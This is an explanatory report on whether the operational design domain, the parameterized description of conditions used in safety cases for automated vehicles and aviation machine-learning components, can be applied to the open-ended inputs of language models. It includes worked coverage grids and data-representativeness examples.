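# Whether Natural-Language Inputs Can Be Parameterized Like Driving Scenarios

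## What would it mean to define where a language model may be used?

Engineers who build automated vehicles list the conditions a vehicle is designed for, such as types of road, weather and a range of speeds, and they test it and argue that it is safe only under those conditions. They call the list an operational design domain, or ODD. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no comparable list. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and people then bring them tax questions, love letters, broken code and half-finished thoughts. Some safety researchers think these models need an ODD too, while some people who test software built on them think the inputs are too open-ended to describe. Knowing how safety engineers use an ODD to argue that a system is safe helps explain the disagreement.

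### Safety is a claim about a context

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context of use. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries adopted it later, some after disasters. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) cites the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. Safety standards existed in both cases, but the operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety thoroughly and systematically. Regulators therefore made operators responsible for arguing that their systems are acceptably safe, and gave others the chance to challenge the argument.

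A safety argument depends on where the system will be used. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry ends "for a given application in a given operating environment", and Kelly writes, "Context-free safety is impossible to argue." *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot used in two workplaces. Its maker might claim that the robot will not injure anyone because staff switch off its autonomy before they come near it. That may well be true in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers. It is false in a care home, where the robot has to work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the maker needs a different argument, one about how hard the robot can push.

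*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, where scope means the range of conditions under which the argument holds. The scope section of its sketched case for a language model states how the developer trained the model, which safeguards run alongside it, and that anyone with a free online account can access it. It does not describe what those people will ask, whereas a vehicle's ODD mostly describes the situations the system will have to handle.

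### Attributes, cells and coverage

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the usual definition of an ODD, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic and road features that must be present or absent. A toy version is enough to introduce the vocabulary, though it doesn't show how engineers choose and organise these conditions.

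Parameterization means describing every possible input by its values on a fixed list of attributes. Each attribute is one dimension of the description and has a set of possible values. A toy description of driving could use three attributes: road type (motorway, rural road, city street), weather (clear, light rain, heavy rain, snow) and light (day, dusk, night). One combination of values, such as "motorway, light rain, night", is a cell, and this description has 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells. Any situation the vehicle meets either belongs to one of these cells or lies outside the domain.

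Coverage is the share of cells that tests have exercised. A manufacturer that has driven in 27 of the 36 cells has 75 per cent coverage. Testers can also count pairs of attribute values, a weaker standard that takes far fewer drives to meet. The toy description has 33 pairs (12 of road and weather, 9 of road and light, 12 of weather and light). Each drive exercises three pairs, and twelve well-chosen drives cover all 33.

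Either way, coverage records only where the tests took place, not whether the vehicle passed them. One drive on a damp motorway is enough to mark a cell as covered, even though the cell includes every damp motorway in the country on every night of light rain. Kelly criticizes safety cases that present hundreds of pages of evidence without explaining how it bears on safety. A coverage figure alone is open to the same criticism, because someone still has to argue that the one drive is representative of all the others.

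### Three jobs for one description

Engineers use an ODD in three ways. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025), a study of people driving vehicles remotely, mentions all three: the ODD limits the scope of the safety case, limits the scope of testing, and determines when a fallback must take over from normal driving. These uses are easy to confuse because, in driving, the same list of attributes serves all three, but each requires something quite different from the list.

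A definition of where a model may be used is least demanding when it only has to bound the safety claim. Readers of the safety case must be able to tell which situations the claim covers, but they can determine this afterward. For example, investigators can use weather records to establish whether it was snowing during a crash, even if nothing on board the vehicle could detect snow.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* lists as its first requirement that test cases cover all the essential scenarios in the design. It also mentions the classification tree method, a technique common among carmakers, in which testers split each input factor into classes and then combine the classes into tests. To organise tests this way, testers must also be able to write down the values, produce a situation that has the values they want, and recognise when they have finished.

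The system also has to detect, while it is running, that it has left its domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the conditions that the vehicle's sensors measure satisfy the specification. In effect, the vehicle keeps evaluating one true-or-false statement about the present time and place. When the statement becomes false, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the vehicle should either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a gentler response, in which monitors detect an approaching limit and cut back what the vehicle does before driving becomes unsafe. All of this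 depends on knowing the attribute values in time. Even for vehicles, according to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, the methods for measuring current conditions remain largely unstandardised.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a monitor of this kind can also miss a machine-learning component's failures within the permitted conditions. Staying within the domain is therefore reassuring only if the evidence about the domain was good.

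Declaring a use out of scope limits what a safety case claims, but with a language model it doesn't by itself prevent the use. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use a developer might declare out of scope, and they add that the developer may then have to explain how it will prevent that use. If the model still answers people who describe a rash, the declaration protects whoever wrote the safety case more than it protects those people.

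### What reaches the model

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines a prompt as an input, such as text or an image, that an AI system processes to generate an output. To be useful for describing inputs, the prompt has to mean all the text the model receives before it answers, not just the question a user types. That text usually includes standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, any documents the user attached, and results from other programs, so two users who type the same words can send very different prompts.

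Those other programs, such as a web search, a calculator, a mailbox or a command line, are the model's tools, and tool access means which of them the model can operate. It changes the stakes of a request more than almost anything in the wording. Asked to "clear out my old files," a model with no tools gives advice, while one that can write to the disk may delete them. Tool access looks promising as a candidate attribute because the developer sets it and so knows its value.

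An agent is a system that uses tools and adapts its actions to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. Each tool result is added to the prompt for the next step. After an hour, most of the model's input may be web pages and program output that neither the user nor the developer had seen when the task began. A car that sets out in sunshine can also run into rain, but its makers knew that rain was one of a limited number of conditions it might meet.

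A general-purpose language model is one that its developer offers for an open range of tasks instead of one specified function. The EU's AI Act describes such models as having "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider markets them (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). This generality makes it difficult to define where the model may be used. Someone who builds a narrower product on top of the model can still draw a boundary. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of an assistant for troubleshooting internet connections that receives a cake recipe. The recipe is clearly outside the assistant's domain, even though it is an ordinary input for the underlying general-purpose model.

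### Needing a domain and lacking one

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risks of a general model without a defined domain, because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Evidence that a vehicle is safe on a highway in clear weather does not show that it is safe on city roads or in bad weather, and Khlaaf sees no reason to hold software to a lower standard. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf proposes adapting the ODD to AI and assessing risk separately for each intended use. The paper dates from the months after ChatGPT's release, but its argument still applies because the number of applications has grown since then.

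Work in law and risk management has reached much the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues observe that evaluators of a system built for one task can define its input space and know that the system will operate only there. Evaluators of a general-purpose model lack that knowledge, so Wang and colleagues conclude that regulation should target uses and impacts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that conventional risk assessment requires the scope of an activity to be fully enumerated before deployment. Assessors therefore refuse to approve broad agents whose behaviour they cannot characterise, and many projects never get past the experimental stage. Teams that do get approval usually do so by restricting what the agent may do until it fits the old procedure. The restricted agents are useful, but mostly for narrow, procedural tasks.

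In support of the opposing view, *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) calls the input space of these applications "open and semantically unbounded". Users make typos, write in dialect, get upset and leave things unsaid, so full test coverage is impractical, and a test set that captures all this today soon goes out of date. *PromptPex* (2025), which presents a tool that generates tests for the instructions developers write for a model, describes a related problem with measuring coverage. A tester can count the lines of code that a test executes in an ordinary program, but no such count is available for natural-language instructions because it is hard to say which part of them a given input exercises.

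These positions are compatible. Khlaaf says that an assessment needs a stated domain, and the software testers say that natural language resists complete description. If both are right, developers cannot use the driving method to assess a general-purpose model whose uses are unrestricted. They would have to restrict the uses or find another kind of argument. Buhl and colleagues leave room for another kind of argument. They accept that nobody can assess every risk scenario individually, but hold that a safety case need not be limited to a specific use.

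However, the openness of language does not by itself rule out a useful ODD, because roads are open too. The 36 cells above contain endless variation in rainstorms, puddles, billboards and the moods of other drivers. Dario and colleagues go further and say that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. A vehicle's ODD is useful because it names the differences that matter, on the assumption that whatever it leaves out mostly does not. It can include heavy rain, which blinds cameras, and omit the text on billboards, which seldom changes how a car should brake. It is much less clear that anyone could make the same assumption about language, where one sentence deep in an attached document may change the right answer.

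### Labels are cheap

Any prompt can be labeled with its length and its language or languages, and most can be labeled with something like a topic. Some labels can also set a measurable limit on where a model may be used, much as a speed limit does for driving. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* cites a task in which a model reads about a series of coin flips and reports which side ends up on top. A text with more than the permitted number of flips is out of domain, which anyone can check by counting the flips.

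Labels can also be useful in testing. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) presents STELLAR-D, a framework that represents each test input as a vector (x₁, …, xₙ) of linguistic and semantic features and searches those vectors for inputs that make an application fail. In experiments with five applications and eight language models, guided search found substantially more failures than random testing. It also outperformed combinatorial testing, which works through combinations of feature values much as a coverage target would require. When the search also had to spread out its inputs, it found more types of failure but fewer failures overall. These results are good evidence that features of text can help testers find faults, but weaker evidence that they can organise tests in the way an ODD does, because the testers chose the features, and a search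 that finds no failures provides little evidence about prompts that differ in ways the features do not record.

*PromptPex* specifies which inputs are valid. This specification cannot supply a coverage figure, but an application can use it to reject inputs that do not meet it. A description that doesn't work for organising tests can therefore still help a system detect when it has left its domain, at least if the application is narrow enough for someone to have written the specification.

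The question for general-purpose models is therefore whether there is a fixed list of prompt attributes that meets three requirements. Readers of a safety claim must be able to use the list to tell which prompts the claim covers. Testers must be able to draw conclusions about untested prompts from tested ones with the same values. The system or its operator must be able to determine those values before an answer or action does harm. Showing that prompts have describable properties is not enough to establish all this, and a list might well meet one requirement and fail the others. For example, a developer could keep an accurate record of permitted uses and still have no grounds for calling its tests 75 per cent complete.

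## How are driving scenarios described by parameters?

Makers of automated vehicles can start from a published taxonomy, which sorts operating conditions into a hierarchy, rather than invent their own attributes. They can then state which of those conditions their vehicle can handle. Khastgir (2020) wrote the British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, with a steering group that included vehicle developers, an insurer, a county council and the Met Office. The later ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), has the same three top-level headings.

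Scenery is everything that stays in place, including things with moving parts such as traffic lights. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity (the vehicle's links to other vehicles, roadside equipment and positioning satellites). Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, whose speed counts as an attribute. Each heading has attributes, and most of those have sub-attributes. The sample below is from PAS 1883.

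| Heading | Attribute | Sub-attribute | Sample values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Drivable area | Type | motorway, A road, B road, minor road, slip road, parking, shared space |
| Scenery | Drivable area | Surface | asphalt, cobblestones, gravel; icy, flooded, wet |
| Scenery | Junctions | Roundabout | normal, compact, double, large, mini; with or without signals |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Rainfall | light (under 2.5 mm/h), moderate (2.5–7.6), heavy (7.6–50), violent (50–100), cloudburst (over 100) |
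| Environmental conditions | Illumination | Day or night | day (above 2,000 lux), night (below 1 lux), low light in between |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Agent type | vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, animals |
| Dynamic elements | Subject vehicle | Speed | a maximum, such as 70 mph |

Even weather is hard to quantify. Rain can change within seconds and within tens of metres, so Khastgir requires any rainfall limit to include the period and area it applies to, and warns that the rain falling on the car may be well above the average. Useful snowfall rates are even harder to define, so the specification grades snow by how far a person can see, with more than a kilometre counting as light snow and less than half a kilometre as heavy. Whoever writes an ODD may also choose different rain bands from those in the table, but the attribute and its unit stay the same.

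The German PEGASUS project used a different scheme, with six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary modifications, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) calls this the most widely adopted structured model for scenario-based testing. The six layers cover much the same things as the ISO headings but group them differently, which suggests that engineers broadly agree about what matters on a road.

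### The standards today

ISO 34503 is still in its first edition, from August 2023. The catalogue of BSI, the British standards body, shows that PAS 1883:2020 lapsed on 25 March 2025. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying ISO 34503, now has the number PAS 1883. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide's scope includes worked examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time, and extra attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users.

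In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) point out that existing taxonomies rely mostly on natural language and give testing tools no standard exchange format. They translated the ISO taxonomy into code that checks each entry. Their example code accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and only left-hand or right-hand travel. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, an industry standard that addresses the same gap, on 3 April 2025. OpenODD defines a data model for ODDs and lets engineers convert them between formats such as spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format that programs can read.

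### Stating and monitoring the limits

An ODD statement selects values from the taxonomy. Khastgir shows two ways to write one. A checklist puts "yes", "no" or a limit beside each attribute, while a text version uses sentences of a fixed form, such as "For rainfall, we allow [up to 10 mm/h]." This example comes from the ODD for a trial by the Capri project in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD also permits shared space, wind up to 15 metres per second and surface cracks, but excludes public roads and potholes.

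Sentences can express dependencies that a checklist tends to miss, such as a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. They can also lose information. The Capri checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", whereas the text version allows them without a depth limit.

An ODD also needs a rule for whatever it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a restrictive mode that excludes anything the author leaves out and a permissive mode that includes it. Under PAS 1883, a maker who allows roundabouts without specifying which kinds has to handle every kind in the taxonomy.

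The system must monitor the attributes of its operational design domain (ODD) while it drives, although in trials a safety operator or dispatcher may do this instead. Detailed monitoring requirements are outside the standard's scope. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which someone plans to deploy the vehicle, and from the current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle now. ISO also acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so it asks for fallback manoeuvres.

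Both taxonomies are mainly for automation at level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over, and level 4, where the vehicle needs no such driver within its domain. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, and ISO describes its ODD as "unlimited". Such a vehicle is the closest thing in driving to a general-purpose language model. Its testers could still use the taxonomy to organise their work, but they could not declare any combination of conditions out of scope.

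### One scenario at three levels

An ODD lists conditions, and a scenario adds behaviour within them, such as a car braking or a pedestrian stepping out. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) note that proving safety by test mileage alone costs too much at higher levels of automation. They propose varying scenarios deliberately instead. Experts who look for hazards need descriptions in ordinary language, but a simulator needs numbers, so the paper describes each scenario at three levels.

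A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway with a curve.

A logical scenario replaces each of those terms with parameters and gives every parameter a range. "Curve" becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, and each vehicle gets a position along the lane. With ranges invented here for illustration, the result might be:

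- lane width between 3.5 and 3.8 m
- curve radius between 500 and 900 m
- position of the car, x₁, between 0 and 150 m
- position of the truck, x₂, between 20 and 200 m
- x₂ > x₁

The last line keeps only part of the meaning of the word "follows". Engineers can also assign probability distributions to the ranges, or specify correlations between parameters, such as lane width and curve radius.

A concrete scenario picks one value for each parameter, for example a width of 3.6 m, a radius of 650 m, the car at 40 m and the truck at 85 m, which puts the truck 45 m ahead. Positions of 120 m for the car and 60 m for the truck would be within both ranges but break the inequality, so a program could discard that combination. To turn a concrete scenario into a test, engineers must add the behaviour they expect, such as keeping a safe distance.

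Industry has adopted this scheme. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) applies the same distinction to ODDs. The version in words covers more situations than the version in parameters, and the paper identifies this mismatch as a major source of gaps in specifications.

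Continuous ranges also contain infinitely many concrete scenarios. Testers can choose among them systematically, such as by taking values at the edges of each range, but Menzel and colleagues note that these methods do not determine what coverage figure would be meaningful. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, researchers are still working on that question in 2026.

### A grid of 240 cells

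A small grid shows what a coverage figure depends on. Suppose a maker describes driving by four attributes:

- road type: motorway, A road, B road, minor road
- rain: none, light, moderate, heavy
- light: day, low light, night
- speed: up to 20 mph, 20–30, 30–40, 40–60, 60–70

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 cells. Suppose the vehicle never exceeds 40 mph in rain, and the minor roads on its routes have a 40 mph limit. The rain rule removes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 cells. The minor-road rule removes 24, but the rain rule has already removed 18 of those, so 162 cells remain. A maker that has tested 81 of them can report 50 per cent coverage. Without the two rules, the same 81 cells would be about 34 per cent of the total.

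The figure also depends on which attributes the maker chose. Wind affects a tall van, for example, and adding the 13 wind bands that PAS 1883 suggests would increase the grid from 240 cells to 3,120. Even the larger grid would have no attribute for parked cars or for a cyclist without lights.

Testing every cell in the grid does not give a failure rate either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* explains why with the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, and a colleague who reverses the numbers measures 86 per cent. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the program's accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. Both testers covered both animals, but neither had a representative sample. Spreading drives evenly over the 162 cells would cause the same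 error, because heavy rain at night would count as much as a dry afternoon.

### Five conditions that make the grid useful

Engineers can use a grid like this because driving meets several conditions. No standard lists them. The five below are this report's own analysis, made to compare driving with language, and someone else might reasonably divide them differently.

1. There is a finite, agreed list of attributes. A coverage percentage needs a denominator, and the list supplies it. Anyone can write a finite list, so the agreement matters just as much: if two makers use different lists, nobody can compare their figures, and a regulator cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. The list does not have to be exhaustive. In a concept paper that preceded OpenODD, ASAM accepts that no list of attributes ever will be, and asks instead that each ODD place every attribute on the chosen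 list inside or outside its boundary.

2. The values are known at the time of use. A vehicle can read its speed from its own instruments and the road type from a map, and it can get rainfall from a sensor or a weather service. Without these values, it could not tell that it had left its domain.

3. The values are bounded or ordered. Testers can try every road type because there are only a few. Rain has no short list of values, but it has an order, so testers can drive at the permitted maximum and at some points below it, then argue about the rest. The argument can fail. Difficulty does not rise or fall steadily with brightness, for example, because a low sun can dazzle a camera that works well at noon and at dusk. Still, an order at least tells testers where to look, and they would have no such help with an attribute whose values were endless and unordered.

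4. Testers can rule out impossible combinations. Physics excludes some (a car cannot follow a truck that is behind it), while traffic law and the vehicle's own limits exclude others. If testers could not identify these cells, they would waste effort on tests that cannot occur, and they would never know whether 60 per cent coverage meant that they had 40 per cent still to do or had already finished.

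5. The system behaves similarly within a cell. This condition carries most of the weight, since without it a drive in one cell is evidence about that drive only. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* formulates a "uniformity hypothesis" and uses it to decide when to stop dividing the domain into finer parts. Physics gives some support in driving, because a car's stopping distance from 40 mph on a given wet surface is much the same on Tuesday as on Thursday. Whether its camera software recognises a pedestrian equally well on both days is something that engineers have to find out.

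Limiting a safety claim to certain conditions mainly requires the agreed list of parameters. Triggering a fallback also requires knowing their values in time to act. Drawing conclusions from tests depends above all on the system behaving similarly within a cell of the parameter space.

### Where driving falls short

Driving meets these conditions only in part. The ODDs that companies publish are much vaguer than the standards. *ODD-diLLMma* (Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum) reviewed the descriptions of ten commercial driving systems and found that General Motors excludes "rain" and comma.ai excludes "heavy rain", and there is no way to tell whether they mean the same thing. Tesla uses "rain" for one of its features and "heavy rain" for most of the others. Several descriptions exclude "sharp" curves, although engineers have a precise measure of curvature.

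Hildebrandt and colleagues then checked images from comma.ai's own driving data against the 11 attributes in that company's published ODD. In samples of 500 images from each of two datasets, 46.4 and 42.4 per cent fell outside the ODD. These figures are probably higher than they would be for the full datasets, because half the images in each sample were ones on which versions of the steering software disagreed by more than 45 degrees, and such images are rare. Even among images on which the versions agreed, 23.6 and 11.2 per cent fell outside the ODD.

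Two of the images showed a drive-through restaurant and a hiking trail. The company surely did not mean to include a hiking trail, but none of its 11 attributes excludes one. The published descriptions mostly list exclusions, so they work in permissive mode, where anything they forget to exclude counts as inside the ODD. A restrictive ODD that listed the permitted types of road would have excluded the trail.

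Restrictive mode does not help with a rare event on a permitted road. If a mattress falls off a lorry on a dry motorway at noon, every attribute in the grid still has a permitted value. Skoglund and colleagues describe the usual response of cutting off the long tail of improbable situations where the remaining risk is low enough. To do that, engineers must estimate the combined risk of situations that nobody has listed. They can justify the cutoff with data on how often such situations happen, but not with the taxonomy alone.

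Ryan and McDermid raise a more basic doubt about the attributes in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper. They argue that people choose attributes according to what people find difficult, such as fog or rain, while a learned component responds to arrays of numbers and may have trouble with something else. Their example is a widely used image-recognition program that labelled street art on a building as a bus. In the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, which they also cite, an automated vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, although the road taxonomies include both pedestrians and cyclists. Ryan and McDermid think that a more detailed ODD would "plug a few more holes" at best and could give engineers false confidence.

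The comma.ai images provide some indirect evidence of how common the problem is. The software versions strongly disagreed on some images, and 30.8 per cent of these in one dataset and 26.4 per cent in the other were inside the ODD on every attribute, so something the list does not record must have made them difficult for at least one version. Most of the strong disagreements still occurred outside the ODD, and images on which the versions agreed were inside it far more often. Human-chosen attributes therefore seem to capture a good part of what makes driving hard for this software, but not enough to treat every image in a cell as equivalent.

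Ryan and McDermid propose keeping the human description, which road and aviation guidance both rely on. Engineers would still use it to design the component. They would then probe the trained model to find where it actually works, and use the gaps to plan safeguards and build better detectors for unfamiliar conditions. Someone would have to translate the model's internal numbers back into terms a safety engineer can use, and retraining might move the boundaries. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is.

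## How has aviation applied the idea to machine-learning components?

Europe's aviation regulator asks for two descriptions of operating conditions, where road engineers usually write one. The operational domain (OD) covers a whole system, such as a landing aid. Aviation guidance reserves the term ODD for the second description, which covers only the component that contains the machine-learning model. The ODD could help with Ryan and McDermid's worry about attributes chosen by people, because engineers could use it to record what causes trouble for the component, if they can find that out.

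### Two levels of description

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, describes its scheme in Issue 2 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Aircraft makers already record the conditions they design a product for, but too informally for systems that learn from data. The OD defines these conditions formally, including weather and geography. It also allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, much as a vehicle's top speed can depend on rain.

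EASA calls the component an AI/ML constituent, meaning the model and the conventional hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The constituent's ODD refines the OD, because conditions that describe a whole aircraft lack the detail needed to collect training data.

Suppose a camera system helps pilots line up with a runway. Its OD might allow daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 km of visibility. A team photographing runways for the training set also needs limits such as the range of distances, the bank angles and the amount of dirt on the lens, which belong in the ODD.

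Developers then use the ODD to select and prepare the data, and later to monitor the inputs the model receives in service. EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for good data. If the ODD omits an attribute because nobody thought of it, the training data, the tests and the monitor can all have the same gap.

For language models, the ODD is harder to write than the OD. A bank could write the OD of an assistant for its staff in an afternoon: employees only, two languages, no access to payments. The ODD of the model inside would have to describe the text that those employees paste in, and the OD would be little help with that.

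Aviation has agreed that an OD or ODD should have a list of attributes, but not yet on what the lists should contain. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) points out that EASA specifies some properties of an OD and an ODD but gives developers no format or method for writing them. It proposes a table format based on ISO 34503, the road taxonomy. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) applied such tables to a collision-avoidance program and produced a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use. This is a good result for the method, but it also means that competent engineers can describe the same function at different levels of detail, in which case their coverage figures would have different denominators.

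### What EASA has published so far

None of this is binding yet. Issue 2, dated March 2024, offers early guidance to companies seeking approval for systems that assist people or work alongside them under supervision. It covers only models that stay frozen after approval, and for now it excludes machine learning from the most critical functions. Aviation engineers give each piece of software an assurance level, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will initially accept no level A or B items in components that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

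The formal rules will build on Issue 2, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA intends to add generative AI later. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

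Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA's announcement (2026) lists the new subjects as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", which includes operations with no person present. The announcement does not mention language models, which Issue 2 had left for later. However, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the opening chapters, reports that Issue 03 brings them into scope. According to the guide, developers could use ready-made language models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful performance evaluation. The scope is still limited to systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence.

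If the blogger's account is right, aviation would accept a language model as a component once someone has assigned it a task. Khlaaf proposed something similar for AI in general.

The same guide reports that EASA describes the OD and ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can trace a behaviour in conventional software back to a requirement and the code that implements it, but can say only that a learned component's behaviour occurred within the declared conditions. This is a much weaker statement, and its value depends on how well the conditions are described and how well the evidence covers them.

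Engineers may soon have more detailed instructions in ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard from the working groups whose progress EASA follows. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from June, gives the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026.

### Complete and representative data

EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD and are both complete and representative. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that complete data include the relevant combinations of parameter values. Representative data follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes, so common situations are also common in the data. EASA names some statistical tests but sets no thresholds, so developers must decide how closely the data should match that distribution.

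Developers first need a target distribution for each parameter. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking it from real-world records if there are any. Otherwise they recommend, in order of preference, a representative simulation, a physically reasonable assumption such as a normal distribution, or experts or existing standards. If none of these provides a distribution, the developer flags the parameter as undefined.

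To compare the data with the target, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a parameter divided into intervals is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here P(x) is the target share of interval x and Q(x) is its share of the data. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the other aircraft should be above one's own in half of all encounters, but is above in 80 per cent of those in the data. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. On the paper's suggested scale, a divergence below 0.05 is excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 is good, 0.15 to 0.30 is moderate, and 0.50 or more is a failure. The scale is the team's own guidance and has no regulatory force.

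An empty interval would make the divergence infinite, so the method treats it as holding one millionth of the data. If an interval that should hold 1 per cent of the data is empty and the rest of the data match the target, the divergence is about 0.08, which still counts as "good", even though the missing 1 per cent could be the steepest descents. A data set can therefore be fairly representative and still have a gap, which is a reason to ask for completeness as well.

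The team also examined the chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA names, and found it unsuitable for data sets as large as theirs. Such tests check whether the data could have come from the target distribution, and with enough data they reject even a trivial mismatch. Stefani and colleagues describe a related problem in an earlier project by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, where the tests could reject data that visually matched the target.

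Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first and completeness second. If combinations are missing, developers add them and start again. The two requirements conflict, because each rare combination developers add for completeness makes rare events slightly more common in the data than in flight.

### From 55 million cells to 76,416

The fullest worked example of completeness is also about collision avoidance. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examine VerticalCAS, a program that advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude when another aircraft comes close. They describe each encounter with five variables and divide each variable's range into intervals.

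| Variable | Range | Intervals | Intervals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The altitude intervals are 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Multiplying the third column gives 55,296,000 cells.

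The team then fixes two of the variables. In the team's scenarios, the other aircraft always flies level, so one interval is enough for its rate. The team also reduces the previous advice to one value, because that variable is there to stop the program from changing its advice every second and does not describe where the aircraft are. This leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells, 99.7 per cent fewer than before.

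Nearly all of the reduction comes from fixing these variables, not from physics. Fixing them also narrows the claim, because other aircraft do climb and descend in real encounters, and a program that takes its previous advice as an input may respond differently when that advice changes. The 192,000 cells are a reasonable grid for a demonstration with a level-flying intruder, but a developer seeking approval for a real system would have to test the other values or declare them outside the ODD.

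Physics comes in at the next step. The team counts vertical separation of 100 feet or less at closest approach as a near-collision. One's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest separation in feet from which a near-collision is still possible is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ).

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. Two aircraft 900 feet apart vertically cannot come within 100 feet of each other in that time, so nobody has to test that cell. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit reaches 1,500 feet, so the whole altitude range stays in the grid.

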